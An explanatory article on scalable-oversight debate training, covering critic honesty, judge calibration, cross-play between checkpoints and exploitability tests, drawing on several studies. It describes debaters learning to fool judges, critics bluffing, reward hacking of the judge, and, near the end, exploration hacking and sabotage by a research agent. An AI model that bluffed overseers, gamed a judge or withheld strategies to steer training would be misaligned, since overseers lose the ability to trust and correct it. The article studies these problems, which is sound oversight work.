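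The argument depends on the critic affecting the judge differently when a solution is right than when it is wrong, even if the critic says the same thing in both cases. Similarly, an attorney's lies do little harm as long as guilty and innocent clients still fare differently. Kenton and colleagues admit that their critic fell short of this, because it raised real objections but also demanded that the judge recognize a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". They also worry that the word limits needed to contain such behavior may suppress substantive criticism.

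Joint training adds another reason to care about the critic's honesty, because the judge would learn from the whole debate, including the parts a developer later discards. The judge would learn nothing from a critic that attacks every solution in the same words.

### Does the critic have to learn at all?

Freezing the critic brought no benefit in preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues. This simple approach is meant to stop a critic from becoming dominant, because its tricks would never improve and the proposer could learn to answer them.

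Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, reached a different result in 2026. Its researchers trained no models. They imitated training by best-of-N sampling, which Radhakrishnan had also used on Anthropic's debaters. The procedure for each question was as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions.
2. The same model writes 50 critiques of each solution, with instructions never to concede that it is correct.
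3. A weaker Qwen model reads each solution with one critique and answers yes or no to whether the solution is correct. Its probability of answering yes is the solution's score.
4. For each solution, the researchers calculate the average score it would get if the critic wrote *m* critiques and kept the most damaging.
5. They then calculate how often the proposer would be right if it wrote *n* solutions and kept the one with the highest of these scores.

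They could calculate steps 4 and 5 exactly, without generating new text. If a pool holds *N* texts and a text ranks *r*-th from the bottom, drawing *n* texts with replacement and keeping the best selects it with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ

The best of 50 solutions has a 2% chance of being selected when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. Raising *n* strengthens the proposer and raising *m* strengthens the critic, so the researchers could study each side separately.

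An invented example shows how a stronger critic could help. Suppose each solution has only three critiques, and just one of those aimed at the wrong solution finds its error:

| Solution | Scores after each critique | Average score | Score if the critic keeps the better of two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Right | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The proposer would keep the wrong solution against an ordinary critic and the right one against the stronger critic. But the same selection can also make the proposer abandon a correct answer. This would happen if the scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 belonged to the right solution and the low score came from a successful bluff, so a stronger critic helps only if its most damaging critiques tend to be true.

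The researchers also added 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question then required about 52,500 texts and $500, so the study covers just 28 questions. These were programming contest problems, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems to be proved in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Most were questions that Claude usually got wrong.

When the proposer chose the solutions that the judge rated highest, with no critic, it won more often on the programming questions but was right less often. On the visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critic largely reversed the loss of accuracy on the programming questions and helped with the Lean proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on the proofs. Extra thinking by the proposer helped more than debate on the proofs, but less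 than debate on the other two kinds of question.

However, strengthening either the critic or the rebuttal made no detectable difference to the proposer's accuracy on average. Arcadia Alignment does not claim that the true effect is zero. The more strongly the calculation favors the best critiques, the fewer texts it uses, so its estimates become noisier where an effect would be largest.

A stronger critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, usually by finding a numerical counterexample. One program used a guessed formula for the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. In a weak critique, the critic tested the formula on a tiny network, miscalculated the right answer as 6 and reported that the program agreed. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a strong critique, the critic tested the same network, calculated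 the right answer as 4 and pointed out that the program gave 6. The judge's estimate fell to zero. The right answer is 5, so the critic had miscalculated again, but the program was indeed wrong. On another question, even the strongest critic couldn't find a working counterexample, and selecting its most damaging critiques made the proposer's choices worse.

### Why the two studies may disagree

The studies applied different amounts of optimization pressure. Best-of-N sampling can only choose among texts that the untrained model already writes, while reinforcement learning can gradually make a very rare text common. Arcadia Alignment suggests that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit an ordinary one, and its proposers may never have learned to do this.

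Best-of-N also treats every question separately, whereas reinforcement learning trains the same weights on every question and so can find a trick that works on all of them. Kenton and colleagues saw a sign that this matters when they trained on only a fifth of their problems. The skill of convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than the skill of solving them. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas the mathematics varies. If the proposer finds such a trick, a critic that is still learning can adapt to it, unlike a frozen one.

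The ordinary critic in the best-of-N study also had an advantage that a frozen critic in a training run would usually lack, because each solution's score was an average over 50 critiques. If the judge's score typically varies by 0.3 from one critique to another, the average of 50 varies by only about 0.04. A follow-up comment under Arcadia Alignment's post tried to separate the effect of averaging from that of choosing the strongest critique. Averaging had a large effect, and choosing the strongest critique added very little except on programming questions with rebuttals. If a training run judged each solution after only one critique from a frozen critic, the reward would be much noisier, which could explain some of the disappointing DeepMind results.

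Other differences are harder to weigh. Claude had no private reasoning in the best-of-N study, so its critiques often raised several false alarms before reaching a real flaw, which may have made the judge distrust them. A stronger critic might have been more useful if it could have reasoned privately first. The DeepMind runs with frozen critics were preliminary, and Kenton and colleagues give no accuracy figures for them.

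A fair comparison would train the same proposer against a frozen critic and against a learning one, with the same judge, learning rate and word limit, and several critiques per solution in both cases. If averaging several critiques from a frozen critic worked well enough, only the proposer and the judge would have to learn, and the critic could no longer develop new ways to mislead them. Otherwise, developers would have to keep three learning roles in balance.

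## Keeping the judge accurate and calibrated as the debaters change

Word limits and rebuttals restrain tactics that developers have already seen. A judge that keeps learning could also handle new ones, if its training keeps up with the debaters. The judge also has to stay calibrated, because the debaters' rewards depend on its probabilities.

A developer who has labelled questions can maintain the judge in five steps. None of the debate runs described so far used all five.

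| Step | Tested in debate? | Source of the idea otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Hold out labelled questions | Yes, in Anthropic's 2023 run, where the judge was learning | |
| Train on debates by current and past debaters | Partly, in Hammond and Adam-Day's alternating rounds, but with no comparison run | Prover–verifier games |
| Score the judge's probabilities with a proper scoring rule | Yes, in Anthropic's 2023 run | |
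| Recalibrate the judge | Only once, before the debaters trained, by Arnesen and colleagues | Ordinary classifiers |
| Freeze the judge, then move to unlabelled questions | Freezing only | Radhakrishnan's proposal |

### Held-out questions and old debates

The developer first splits the labelled questions into three sets, for training the judge, adjusting its probabilities and testing it. A judge's probabilities usually roughly match its accuracy on the questions it trained on, even if it is overconfident on new ones, so the training questions can't show how large an adjustment it needs. The set used for adjustment has to be fairly large. If the judge gives a probability of about 90% in 100 debates and is right in 70 of them, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by less than 5 points, so the judge is clearly overconfident. With only 10 such debates, chance would typically shift it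 by about 14 points.

The judge then trains on debates by the current debaters, mixed with debates by earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues, Kim and Lee, and Hammond and Adam-Day all kept old material in this way. Suppose the judge has learned that a stock phrase accompanies wrong answers, and the debaters have stopped using it. If the judge trains only on the latest debates, it may forget this link, and the debaters can start using the phrase again.

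Training on old debates can also distort the judge's probabilities. If the side with more quotations was right 80% of the time in old debates but is right only 60% of the time now, a judge trained on an equal mixture of old and current debates will assign that side a 70% probability, 10 points too high for the current debaters. A sensible compromise is to train the judge on the mixture but adjust its probabilities using current debates alone.

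*Beyond Risk Cues* describes a judge that trains partly on its own debater's arguments. To train that debater, the researchers picked the arguments that most misled an untrained model. A developer could choose the judge's practice debates in the same way. But misleading arguments would then be more common in training than in ordinary debates, and the judge might become too doubtful. Adjusting its probabilities on an ordinary sample of debates would correct this.

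### Scoring probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* gives the judge its best average score when it states its true probability. The log loss from Anthropic's run is one such rule. Suppose a judge says 90% in a group of debates but is right in only 70% of them. Its average log loss is

−0.7 ln 0.9 − 0.3 ln 0.1 = 0.76

If it had said 70%, its loss would have been 0.61. The squared error between the probability and the outcome is also a proper scoring rule. The average probability that the judge gives to the right answer may look like a reasonable reward, but it isn't proper:

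| Judge says | Log loss (lower is better) | Squared error (lower is better) | Average probability for the right answer (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.70 |

A judge trained on the last measure would learn to claim near-certainty. A reward of 1 for every correct verdict has a related flaw, because the judge earns the same reward whether it says 51% or 99%. Judges that explain their rulings, and are therefore trained by reinforcement learning, should instead be rewarded by applying a proper scoring rule to their stated probability.

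### Recalibration changes the debaters' rewards

A proper scoring rule encourages calibration, but a judge can still be overconfident on new debates. Temperature scaling, a standard fix for classifiers, divides the judge's logits by a constant *T*. The developer chooses the *T* that minimizes log loss on held-out debates.

A probability of 90% corresponds to a lead of 2.20, and 70% to a lead of 0.85, so *T* is about 2.6 in the example. Dividing the lead by *T* never changes which side is ahead, so the judge's verdicts and accuracy stay the same.

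The debaters' rewards do change. If the reward is the lead in logits, an argument that earned 2.20 now earns 0.85, and the differences between a debater's attempts shrink by the same factor. With a plain policy gradient, this has the same effect as cutting the learning rate to 38% of its value. Length and KL penalties don't shrink, so they count 2.6 times as much relative to the verdict. Methods such as GRPO that divide by the standard deviation of the rewards cancel the change, unless the reward includes a penalty.

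If the reward is the judge's probability, the effect is uneven. In a balanced debate, a slightly better argument moves the probability about 0.4 times as far as before. In a debate where the judge used to be 99% sure, a slightly better argument moves it almost five times as far. Recalibration therefore makes the debaters learn more from debates that had seemed settled. A developer could avoid sudden changes in the size of the updates by rescaling the rewards to their usual spread after each recalibration.

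Temperature scaling can also hide a weakness that debaters will exploit. Suppose the judge assigns 90% probability to its verdicts in two equally common kinds of debate. In one kind, a quotation decides the debate and the judge is right 95% of the time. In the other, a confident tone sways the judge and it is right 45% of the time. The judge is right 70% of the time overall, so recalibration lowers both probabilities to 70%. Debaters then get as much reward for a confident tone as for a good quotation. If a confident tone is easier to produce and comes to decide four fifths of the debates, the judge will be right only 55% of the time. To fix this, the judge has to learn to distinguish the two kinds of debate.

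In proposer–critic debates, calibration can drift simply because the proposer improves. Suppose half of all solutions are right, and after a certain exchange the judge correctly gives the solution a 70% chance of being right. If 80% of solutions are later right and the exchange is as informative as before, the odds are four times as high, and the judge should give about 90%. Correcting this requires adding a constant to the judge's lead, which dividing by *T* can't do.

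### A judge calibrated in advance

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen and colleagues calibrated a judge and then froze it while the debaters trained. They used the two-choice reading task from Anthropic's run, with passages that only the debaters could see. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them directly. Before any training, it also sided 72% of the time with a consultant, a model that argues without an opponent, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer in half the cases.

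The researchers fine-tuned this judge on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier studies, in which the speakers were people or GPT-4 models. It learned to predict human judges' verdicts and confidence. Although roughly 10% of those verdicts were wrong, the judge became more accurate and better calibrated. Its most reliable probabilities came from the scores it gave to the tokens for each debater's name, rather than from the percentages it wrote out.

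Arnesen and colleagues then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to debate, using a version of *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better one more likely than the worse one, relative to a reference model. Standard DPO only uses which response was better. The modified version also uses how much better it was. If the judge's confidence in the debater's side is C₁ after one speech and C₂ after another, training aims for the model to prefer the first with probability

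σ(7(C₁ − C₂))

With confidences of 80% and 60%, the target is 80%. If the judge were as overconfident as the one in the calibration example, recalibrating it would lower this target to about 65%.

The researchers also had to score speeches from the first turn of a two-turn debate. They had one debater write two opening speeches, then two follow-ups to each, which produced four complete debates. An opening's score was the judge's average confidence over the two debates that contained it. Each set of four debates provided three pairs for training, one of openings and two of follow-ups. After the first round of training, the model debated new questions. The researchers then restarted training from the model's pre-DPO weights, using the pairs from both rounds.

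The researchers tested the model on 433 other questions. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before DPO. Consultants trained in the same way also became more convincing, but the judge became no more accurate with them.

After DPO, the debaters quoted 96% more words from the passages, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. The debaters' win rates with the original judge also had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates under an untrained GPT-4o judge, compared with 0.51 for the consultants. This suggests that debaters learned to argue in ways that are generally useful, while consultants partly learned what worked on one judge.

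The debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could respond. It was nearly as accurate when it read two consultants' arguments side by side (75% correct verdicts, compared with 77% for debate). Having an opponent may therefore help mostly by showing the judge evidence for both answers and by discouraging empty claims during training.

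The judge's calibration seems to have depended on who was speaking. Consultants were right half the time, but before DPO the judge sided with the Llama consultant only 36% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues suspect this was because the judge had learned from people and GPT-4. After DPO, the judge sided with the consultant about half the time, but it was no better at telling true claims from false ones. A developer who checked only how often the judge sided with the consultant would have missed this.

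### When the judge should listen to the critic

Reading a debate may also make an untrained judge worse. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested existing models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven model judges did not improve significantly, whether they voted or discussed the case, so adding judges is not a reliable substitute for training one.

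In their own tests of existing models, Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic classified solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. They reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself. For the three pairs of models that benefited from debate, the judge had done so in at least 91% of the sampled verdicts after a debate. For the two gpt-oss models, the rate was 82% after the proposer argued alone but only 31% after a debate.

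A judge that checks claims may still follow the critic too closely. In a later write-up, Elasky and colleagues report results for the stronger pair of Qwen models, one of the pairs that benefited. The judge's recall (a measure of how many cases it gets right) was 0.88 in debates where the critic was right and 0.47 in debates where the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. The high rate of checking doesn't rule this out, because it was measured only on correct verdicts. But questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder, which would also lower the judge's recall.

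The later write-up also adds mathematics problems, on which debate avoided the harm done by one-sided persuasion but did not otherwise help the gpt-oss judge. The judge scored 0.75 after a debate, 0.68 after a proposer argued alone, and 0.75 when it read the solution with no further argument.

As a judge learns to spot wrong solutions better, the critic helps it less unless the critic improves too. The critic's ability may also limit how much the judge can gain, since for the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score with the critic's help was within 3 points of the critic's own.

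The other consequence is that a calibrated judge can still accept the critic's objections without checking them. Suppose 70% of solutions are right, and the critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. After an objection, the chance that the solution is right falls from 70% to 23%. A judge that always gives the solution a 23% chance of being right after an objection is perfectly calibrated, even if it never reads the objection.

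Training the critic breaks this pattern. The critic trained by Kenton and colleagues often conceded early in the run but rarely did later. If it ends up objecting to every wrong solution and 95% of the right ones, an objection lowers the chance that a solution is right only from 70% to 69%. A frozen judge that still assigns a 23% chance after an objection will reject almost everything, with a log loss of about 1.1 on these debates. A judge that always answers 50–50 would do better, with a log loss of 0.69. A learning judge can recover its calibration by moving to 69%, but it then has to examine what the critic wrote to do better than guessing from the proposer's record.

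### Undecided verdicts and critics that tell the truth

The Anthropic–NYU agenda lets the judge stay at 50% when neither side convinces it. This can give a debater that would otherwise lose an incentive to confuse the judge. Suppose a proposer's reward is the probability the judge assigns to its answer, and the judge would usually assign 0.2 to a wrong answer. If the proposer makes the argument too confusing to follow and the judge stays at 50%, its reward rises to 0.5. To remove this incentive, the judge has to learn from labels how often confusing arguments accompany wrong answers.

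A separate verdict of "draw" that gives each side half a point would create the same problem. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs with a frozen judge, and the results were similar to or worse than training without a critic, though they don't explain why. This is evidence against simply adding draws to the rules, but a judge trained to recognize when it lacks evidence might use them better.

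Elasky and colleagues propose letting the debaters settle some cases themselves. If the critic disagrees with the proposer, one side gains reward and the other loses it. If they agree, neither gains reward, and both lose reward if they are wrong. The researchers had not yet trained models this way.

Suppose the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A critic that agrees with a correct solution gets 0, so bluffing has a higher expected reward only if it fools the judge more than half the time. If the critic's reward is instead the judge's probability of rejecting the solution, even a bluff that rarely works gets more than an honest concession. The proposal therefore depends on a judge that is not fooled by most bluffs. It also needs a way to detect when both debaters are wrong, either from a label or from a judge that can overrule them.

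Training could also use labels to reward the critic directly for leading the judge to the truth. In the slow experiment by Kenton and colleagues described earlier, the critic had to defend Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct solutions as well as refute its wrong ones, whereas their usual critic gains reward only by attacking solutions.

The researchers suspect that the frozen judge may have been too hard to persuade. If so, the critic had little to learn from. Suppose the judge accepts a wrong solution 97% of the time, almost regardless of the critique. With eight votes per debate, 78% of critiques would get no votes and so earn the same reward. If the judge accepted it 80% of the time, only 17% would. A judge that learns to be less certain could therefore help the critic learn too, although no experiment has tested this.

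### Evidence from outside the judge

A weak judge can also learn from what stronger models argue. Kenton and colleagues report that Lang, Huang and Li fine-tuned a weak supervisor on data generated by strong debaters (*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, 2025). This line of research aims to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one.

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a related method in which two models argue for several rounds about whether an answer to a science question is right. The weak model reads both sides' final explanations and labels the answer, and the strong model trains on those labels. Neither method rewards its debaters for winning, so the weak model faces little of the pressure that a debate judge would. A supervisor that learns from strong debaters without independent labels may also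 adopt their mistakes.

An outside check can keep training tied to the facts. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator and a critic together without a learning judge. In one task, the generator wrote a short biography and the critic flagged one claim in it as wrong. An external validator then checked that claim against Wikipedia. The critic earned a reward of 1 if the claim was wrong; otherwise the generator did.

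RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89% in eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. A method that checked every fact reached 87% and needed 439,000 checks. RLAC needed only 77,000 because its critic directs the checks to doubtful facts.

Wu and colleagues tested how much the validator mattered by replacing its rulings with random ones in runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. The share of correct facts was 60.7% after this training, compared with 61.9% for the untrained model and 81.7% after normal training. Because random rulings carry no information, this experiment can't show how many mistakes a validator can make before training fails. On programming tasks, training raised the average score even though the available tests were imperfect.

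They also tried freezing the critic. In the programming runs, the share of its test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42% to 34%, while a learning critic's share stayed above 39%. In the biographies, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, 82.5%, but the generator achieved this by stating fewer facts. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 when the critic was learning.

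A debate could use the same kind of anchor. The debaters would argue until they identified a single factual claim they disagreed on, and the developer would pay to have it checked. The result could reward the debaters and also serve as a training label for the judge. However, checking a claim doesn't check the conclusions drawn from it. *Beyond Risk Cues* verifies every quotation automatically, but because genuine quotations can be used to support a false conclusion, it also includes a set of misleading arguments built entirely from genuine evidence.

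### Freezing the judge for unlabelled questions

The last step is to freeze the judge and train the debaters on questions without known answers. Before doing so, the developer should test the judge against debaters trained specifically to fool it, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their verifiers. Low log loss against the debaters the judge trained with shows only that the judge has adapted to those debaters.

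It is not known whether a trained judge's skill carries over to a new task. Arnesen and colleagues tested on different questions, but these were still reading-comprehension questions of the same type. Calibration may carry over even less well than accuracy. If solutions to the new task are right more or less often than before, the judge's probabilities will be off, and the developer can't calculate the correction without labels.

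The debaters also keep learning after the judge is frozen, so the judge will gradually go out of date. The developer could check for this without new labels by occasionally having the current debaters argue some of the old labelled questions. If a judge's exploitable errors are similar across questions, as Kenton and colleagues suggest, a trick learned on the new task should also raise the judge's log loss on the old questions. The developer could then retrain the judge on those debates and freeze it again. This check would miss tricks that work only on the new task, so the developer would still need experts to answer a small sample of the new questions.

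## Measuring whether a run is improving, cycling or being exploited

A steady win rate for each side is the easiest thing to track in a debate run, but it is weak evidence of progress. If Alice, the proposer, and Bob, the critic, each win half their debates throughout training, they may be improving at the same pace, standing still, or cycling through tactics that beat one another. Alice's answers may also be getting better or worse at the same win rate, because the judge can be wrong. Apart from Anthropic's 2023 run, the debate experiments below kept the judge frozen or trained no models.

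### Matches between checkpoints

Cross-play can tell these cases apart. The developer saves copies of both debaters at several points in training, called checkpoints, and has every saved Alice debate every saved Bob. These are Alice's win rates in three invented runs:

| Run | Bob's checkpoint | Early Alice | Middle Alice | Late Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | Early | 50% | 70% | 85% |
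| | Middle | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| | Late | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Standing still | Early | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| | Middle | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| | Late | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Circling | Early | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| | Middle | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| | Late | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Training logs cover only matches between debaters from the same checkpoint, and Alice wins 50% of those in all three runs. A row shows whether Alice has improved, because Bob stays fixed along it. Alice stays fixed down a column, so falling numbers there mean that Bob is getting better. In the circling run, late Alice beats middle Bob but loses to early Bob, because she can no longer counter his old tactic.

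The improving and circling runs differ only in the matches between early and late debaters. Neighboring checkpoints give the same results in both.

A table full of 50s can mean that the debaters have learned nothing or that the judge ignores what they write. Improvement in the table shows only that the debaters are getting better at winning. For example, late Alice may beat early Bob because she has learned to fool the judge.

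With 400 debates per pairing, chance typically shifts each win rate by 2.5 percentage points and the difference between two win rates by 3.5. Nine pairings take 3,600 debates, about as many as the 2026 run on competition mathematics used in seven training steps.

If the judge is also being trained, a single saved version of it has to score every debate in the table. Otherwise, a later version of Alice may win more often only because the judge has changed. Scoring the same debates again with an earlier judge is a useful check. If the later version of Alice wins more often than the early one under the final judge but not under the earlier judge, it has probably adapted to the final judge rather than become more persuasive in general.

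### The cross-play matrix from Google DeepMind

Kenton and colleagues used cross-play to evaluate a debate run with a frozen judge and a 100-word limit for the critic. They matched each checkpoint against opponents from the same point in training and from points 5% of the run earlier and later. Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and Bob until about 25%. Neither improved consistently after those points, and the researchers saw no clear cycling. Alice's accuracy on held-out problems also leveled off at around 40%, so her earlier gains were probably real progress and not part of a cycle.

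If the debaters had cycled quickly after that point, neighboring checkpoints should have kept showing apparent progress, as in the circling table. The matrix is evidence against a fast, strong cycle, but a slow, weak one could go undetected. Suppose one cycle takes 60% of the run, and Alice's win rate against Bobs from other parts of the cycle varies smoothly by up to 6 points either way. Checkpoints 5% of the run apart are then a twelfth of a cycle apart, which shifts her win rate by only 3 points, and that is hard to distinguish from chance with 400 debates per pairing.

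Matches between more distant checkpoints would reveal such a cycle. Alice would be 6 points ahead of a Bob from 15% of the run earlier, but 6 points behind one from 45% earlier. A developer could check for this reversal by taking five checkpoints from the last 60% of training and playing the Alice from each against the Bob from each, which takes 25 pairings.

### Measuring the judge

Cross-play needs no ground-truth labels, but it can't show whether the right side won. On labelled questions, a developer can sort the judge's verdicts into four groups:

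- True positives (TP) are right proposals that the judge accepts.
- True negatives (TN) are wrong proposals that it rejects.
- False positives (FP) are wrong proposals that it accepts.
- False negatives (FN) are right proposals that it rejects.

The *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) combines them into one number:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

It is 1 if every verdict is correct, 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge reads 100 debates and produces 50 true positives, 20 true negatives, 20 false positives and 10 false negatives:

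(50·20 − 20·10) / √(70·60·40·30) = 800 / 2,245 ≈ 0.36

This judge is right 70% of the time. Because 60 of the 100 proposals are right, a judge that accepted everything would already be right 60% of the time, and its MCC would count as 0.

Elasky and colleagues avoided plain accuracy for the same reason, since hearing only a proposer's defense tends to make a judge more likely to agree. They used *macro-F1*, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong proposals and averages the two scores. The judge in the example gets 0.67, and a judge that accepts every proposal gets 0.38.

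Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training, but MCC can also fall because the proposer has improved. The judge in the example accepts 83% of correct proposals and 50% of wrong ones. If the proposer improves until 90% of its proposals are correct and these two rates stay the same, the judge's accuracy rises to 80% but its MCC falls to 0.25. A developer can tell whether the judge itself has changed by plotting both acceptance rates alongside MCC.

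The MCC is also noisy, typically off by about 0.1 with 100 debates and about 0.03 with 1,000. Kenton and colleagues smoothed their curves by summing the four counts over neighboring training steps before calculating the MCC.

### Why reward and accuracy can move apart

If a share *q* of proposals is right, the proposer's average reward is

q × (share of right proposals accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of wrong proposals accepted)

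The reward can therefore rise because the proposals get better or because the judge gets more lenient. In these invented examples, all three later runs begin in the same state:

| State of the run | Right proposals | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Proposer's reward | Correct verdicts | Judge's MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 83% | 50% | 0.70 | 70% | 0.36 |
| Proposer fools the judge | 50% | 96% | 90% | 0.93 | 53% | 0.12 |
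| Critic fools the judge | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.16 | 39% | 0.18 |
| Debate works | 75% | 88% | 20% | 0.71 | 86% | 0.65 |

The reward rises most in the run where the answers get worse, and barely changes in the run where the debate works, because there the judge accepts more correct proposals but fewer wrong ones. The run in which the proposer fools the judge resembles DeepMind's training without a critic, and the one in which the critic fools the judge resembles the competition-mathematics run, where the answers improved while the verdicts got worse.

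Elasky and colleagues point out that a judge that accepts a wrong answer teaches the proposer that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a judge that rejects a right answer only withholds a reward. But when the critic is learning too, rejecting a right answer also rewards the critic for bluffing.

### What the debate adds

A judge's accuracy can rise for reasons unrelated to the debate, such as proposals becoming easier to assess or a learning judge getting better at the subject. A blind judge, which never reads the debate, measures how much accuracy is possible without the arguments. If the judge improves from 70% to 80% correct while the blind judge improves from 62% to 78%, the debate's contribution has fallen from 8 points to 2.

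The comparison is fair only if the blind judge and the main judge train on the same labels for the same number of steps, as they did in Anthropic's 2023 run. *Empirical Progress on Debate* uses "blind judge" differently, for a judge who reads the debate but hasn't read the story under discussion.

Elasky and colleagues suggest testing, before using debate, whether the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Comparing how well the models solve the problems themselves is a poor substitute for these tests. In two of the debater-judge pairs they tested on programming problems, the debater's solve rate was about 9 percentage points higher than the judge's, but debate helped the Qwen judge in one pair and not the gpt-oss judge in the other.

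In joint training, the developer would have to repeat these checks during the run, because the judge may catch up with the critic.

### Training a fresh opponent

Cross-play tests a debater only against opponents that the run produced. A stronger test freezes the debater and the judge, then trains a new opponent to beat that debater. Because only the new opponent is learning, this is an ordinary single-player learning problem, so the test itself can't cycle.

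The test estimates *exploitability*, which measures how badly a player does against its worst possible opponent. Finding that opponent exactly is impractical in large games, so *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) trained an approximation of it using reinforcement learning and search. In small games, the resulting estimate converged to the exact value. In large games, this opponent learned to exploit an agent trained with AlphaZero, a self-play method that is strong at chess and Go.

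Suppose Alice wins 50% of her debates against the Bob she trained with. A new Bob trained to beat her cuts that to 35%, and a new Alice trained to beat the old Bob wins 60%. The gap between 60% and 35% would be zero at equilibrium, so the original pair is at least 25 points away from it. The true gap could be larger, because better-trained opponents might find more weaknesses. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) makes the same point about exploiters trained for a board game.

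If a newly trained exploiter fails to beat an agent, that is weak evidence that the agent is robust unless the same training method has produced an exploiter that beat another opponent. Running the method against an early checkpoint of the agent provides a comparison. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports this comparison across checkpoints of an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker. The exploiter earned less against more advanced checkpoints but still won about 0.25 units per round, so the agent was getting harder to exploit but still had weaknesses.

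*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (Sukovic and Radanovic, 2024) applied this test to debate. The debaters were small neural networks that argued about treatments for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient record had 44 entries, such as heart rate and age. The debaters chose six of these to show the judge, which then decided between two treatments. One was the treatment the clinician had given, which the researchers counted as the right one, and the other was a randomly chosen alternative. They trained the judge beforehand and kept it fixed.

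With six random entries, the judge picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time. When a trained agent chose all six in support of that treatment, accuracy rose to about 90%, whether the agent had trained alone or in debate. The researchers then froze each agent and trained a new opponent, called a confuser, to argue for the other treatment:

| How the frozen agent had trained | Judge's accuracy without a confuser | Judge's accuracy with a confuser |
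|---|---|---|
| Alone | About 90% | 38% |
| In self-play | About 90% | About 85% |
| Against an opponent that got 25 times as many training steps | About 90% | About 85% |

Without the confuser, the three agents would have looked equally good. The agent that had trained alone presented its three entries before the confuser presented any, while the others took turns with the confuser, so the comparison isn't perfectly even. But the agent that had trained alone did even worse when it took turns, which it hadn't practiced.

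This design mostly fits language-model debate, but its agents could only choose among true facts, while a language model can make up false ones. The test also covered only agents defending the right treatment. A developer would need to test debaters defending wrong answers too, since a robust defense of a false answer is a bad sign.

Labels also help explain why a fresh Bob wins. If he makes the judge reject more wrong proposals, he is finding real flaws that the old Bob missed, but if he makes it reject more correct ones, he has found a weakness in the judge. In joint training, the judge also needs to be tested against a fresh one. The developer can train a new judge on the latest debates and compare the two judges' log loss on held-out questions. If the new judge does much better, the current one has failed to keep up with the debaters or has settled on a poor rule.

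Starting the newcomer from a copy of the frozen model saves training, as in the Diplomacy experiment. However, the copy may share the frozen model's blind spots, so some newcomers should start from a different model.

### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to prove before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. One of its main claims is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by switching to any other policy, however different. They divide this into three parts:

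1. A pair of models at such an equilibrium exists and doesn't need unrealistic amounts of computation. A mathematical proof would have to show this.
2. Training has settled at a local equilibrium, where neither debater gains from small changes. The suggested evidence is that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable.
3. This local equilibrium is also approximately global.

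Diminishing returns are weak evidence for the second part, since debaters that cycle through strategies can also have a flat reward curve. Playing distant checkpoints against each other would give stronger evidence, as would training fresh opponents from copies of the frozen models. Neither test would settle the third part, because there may be a better strategy that no debater has tried.

Buhl and colleagues see the main threat to the third part as *exploration hacking*, where a model avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, a critic might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The developer would need evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards in this way, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust evidence of this.

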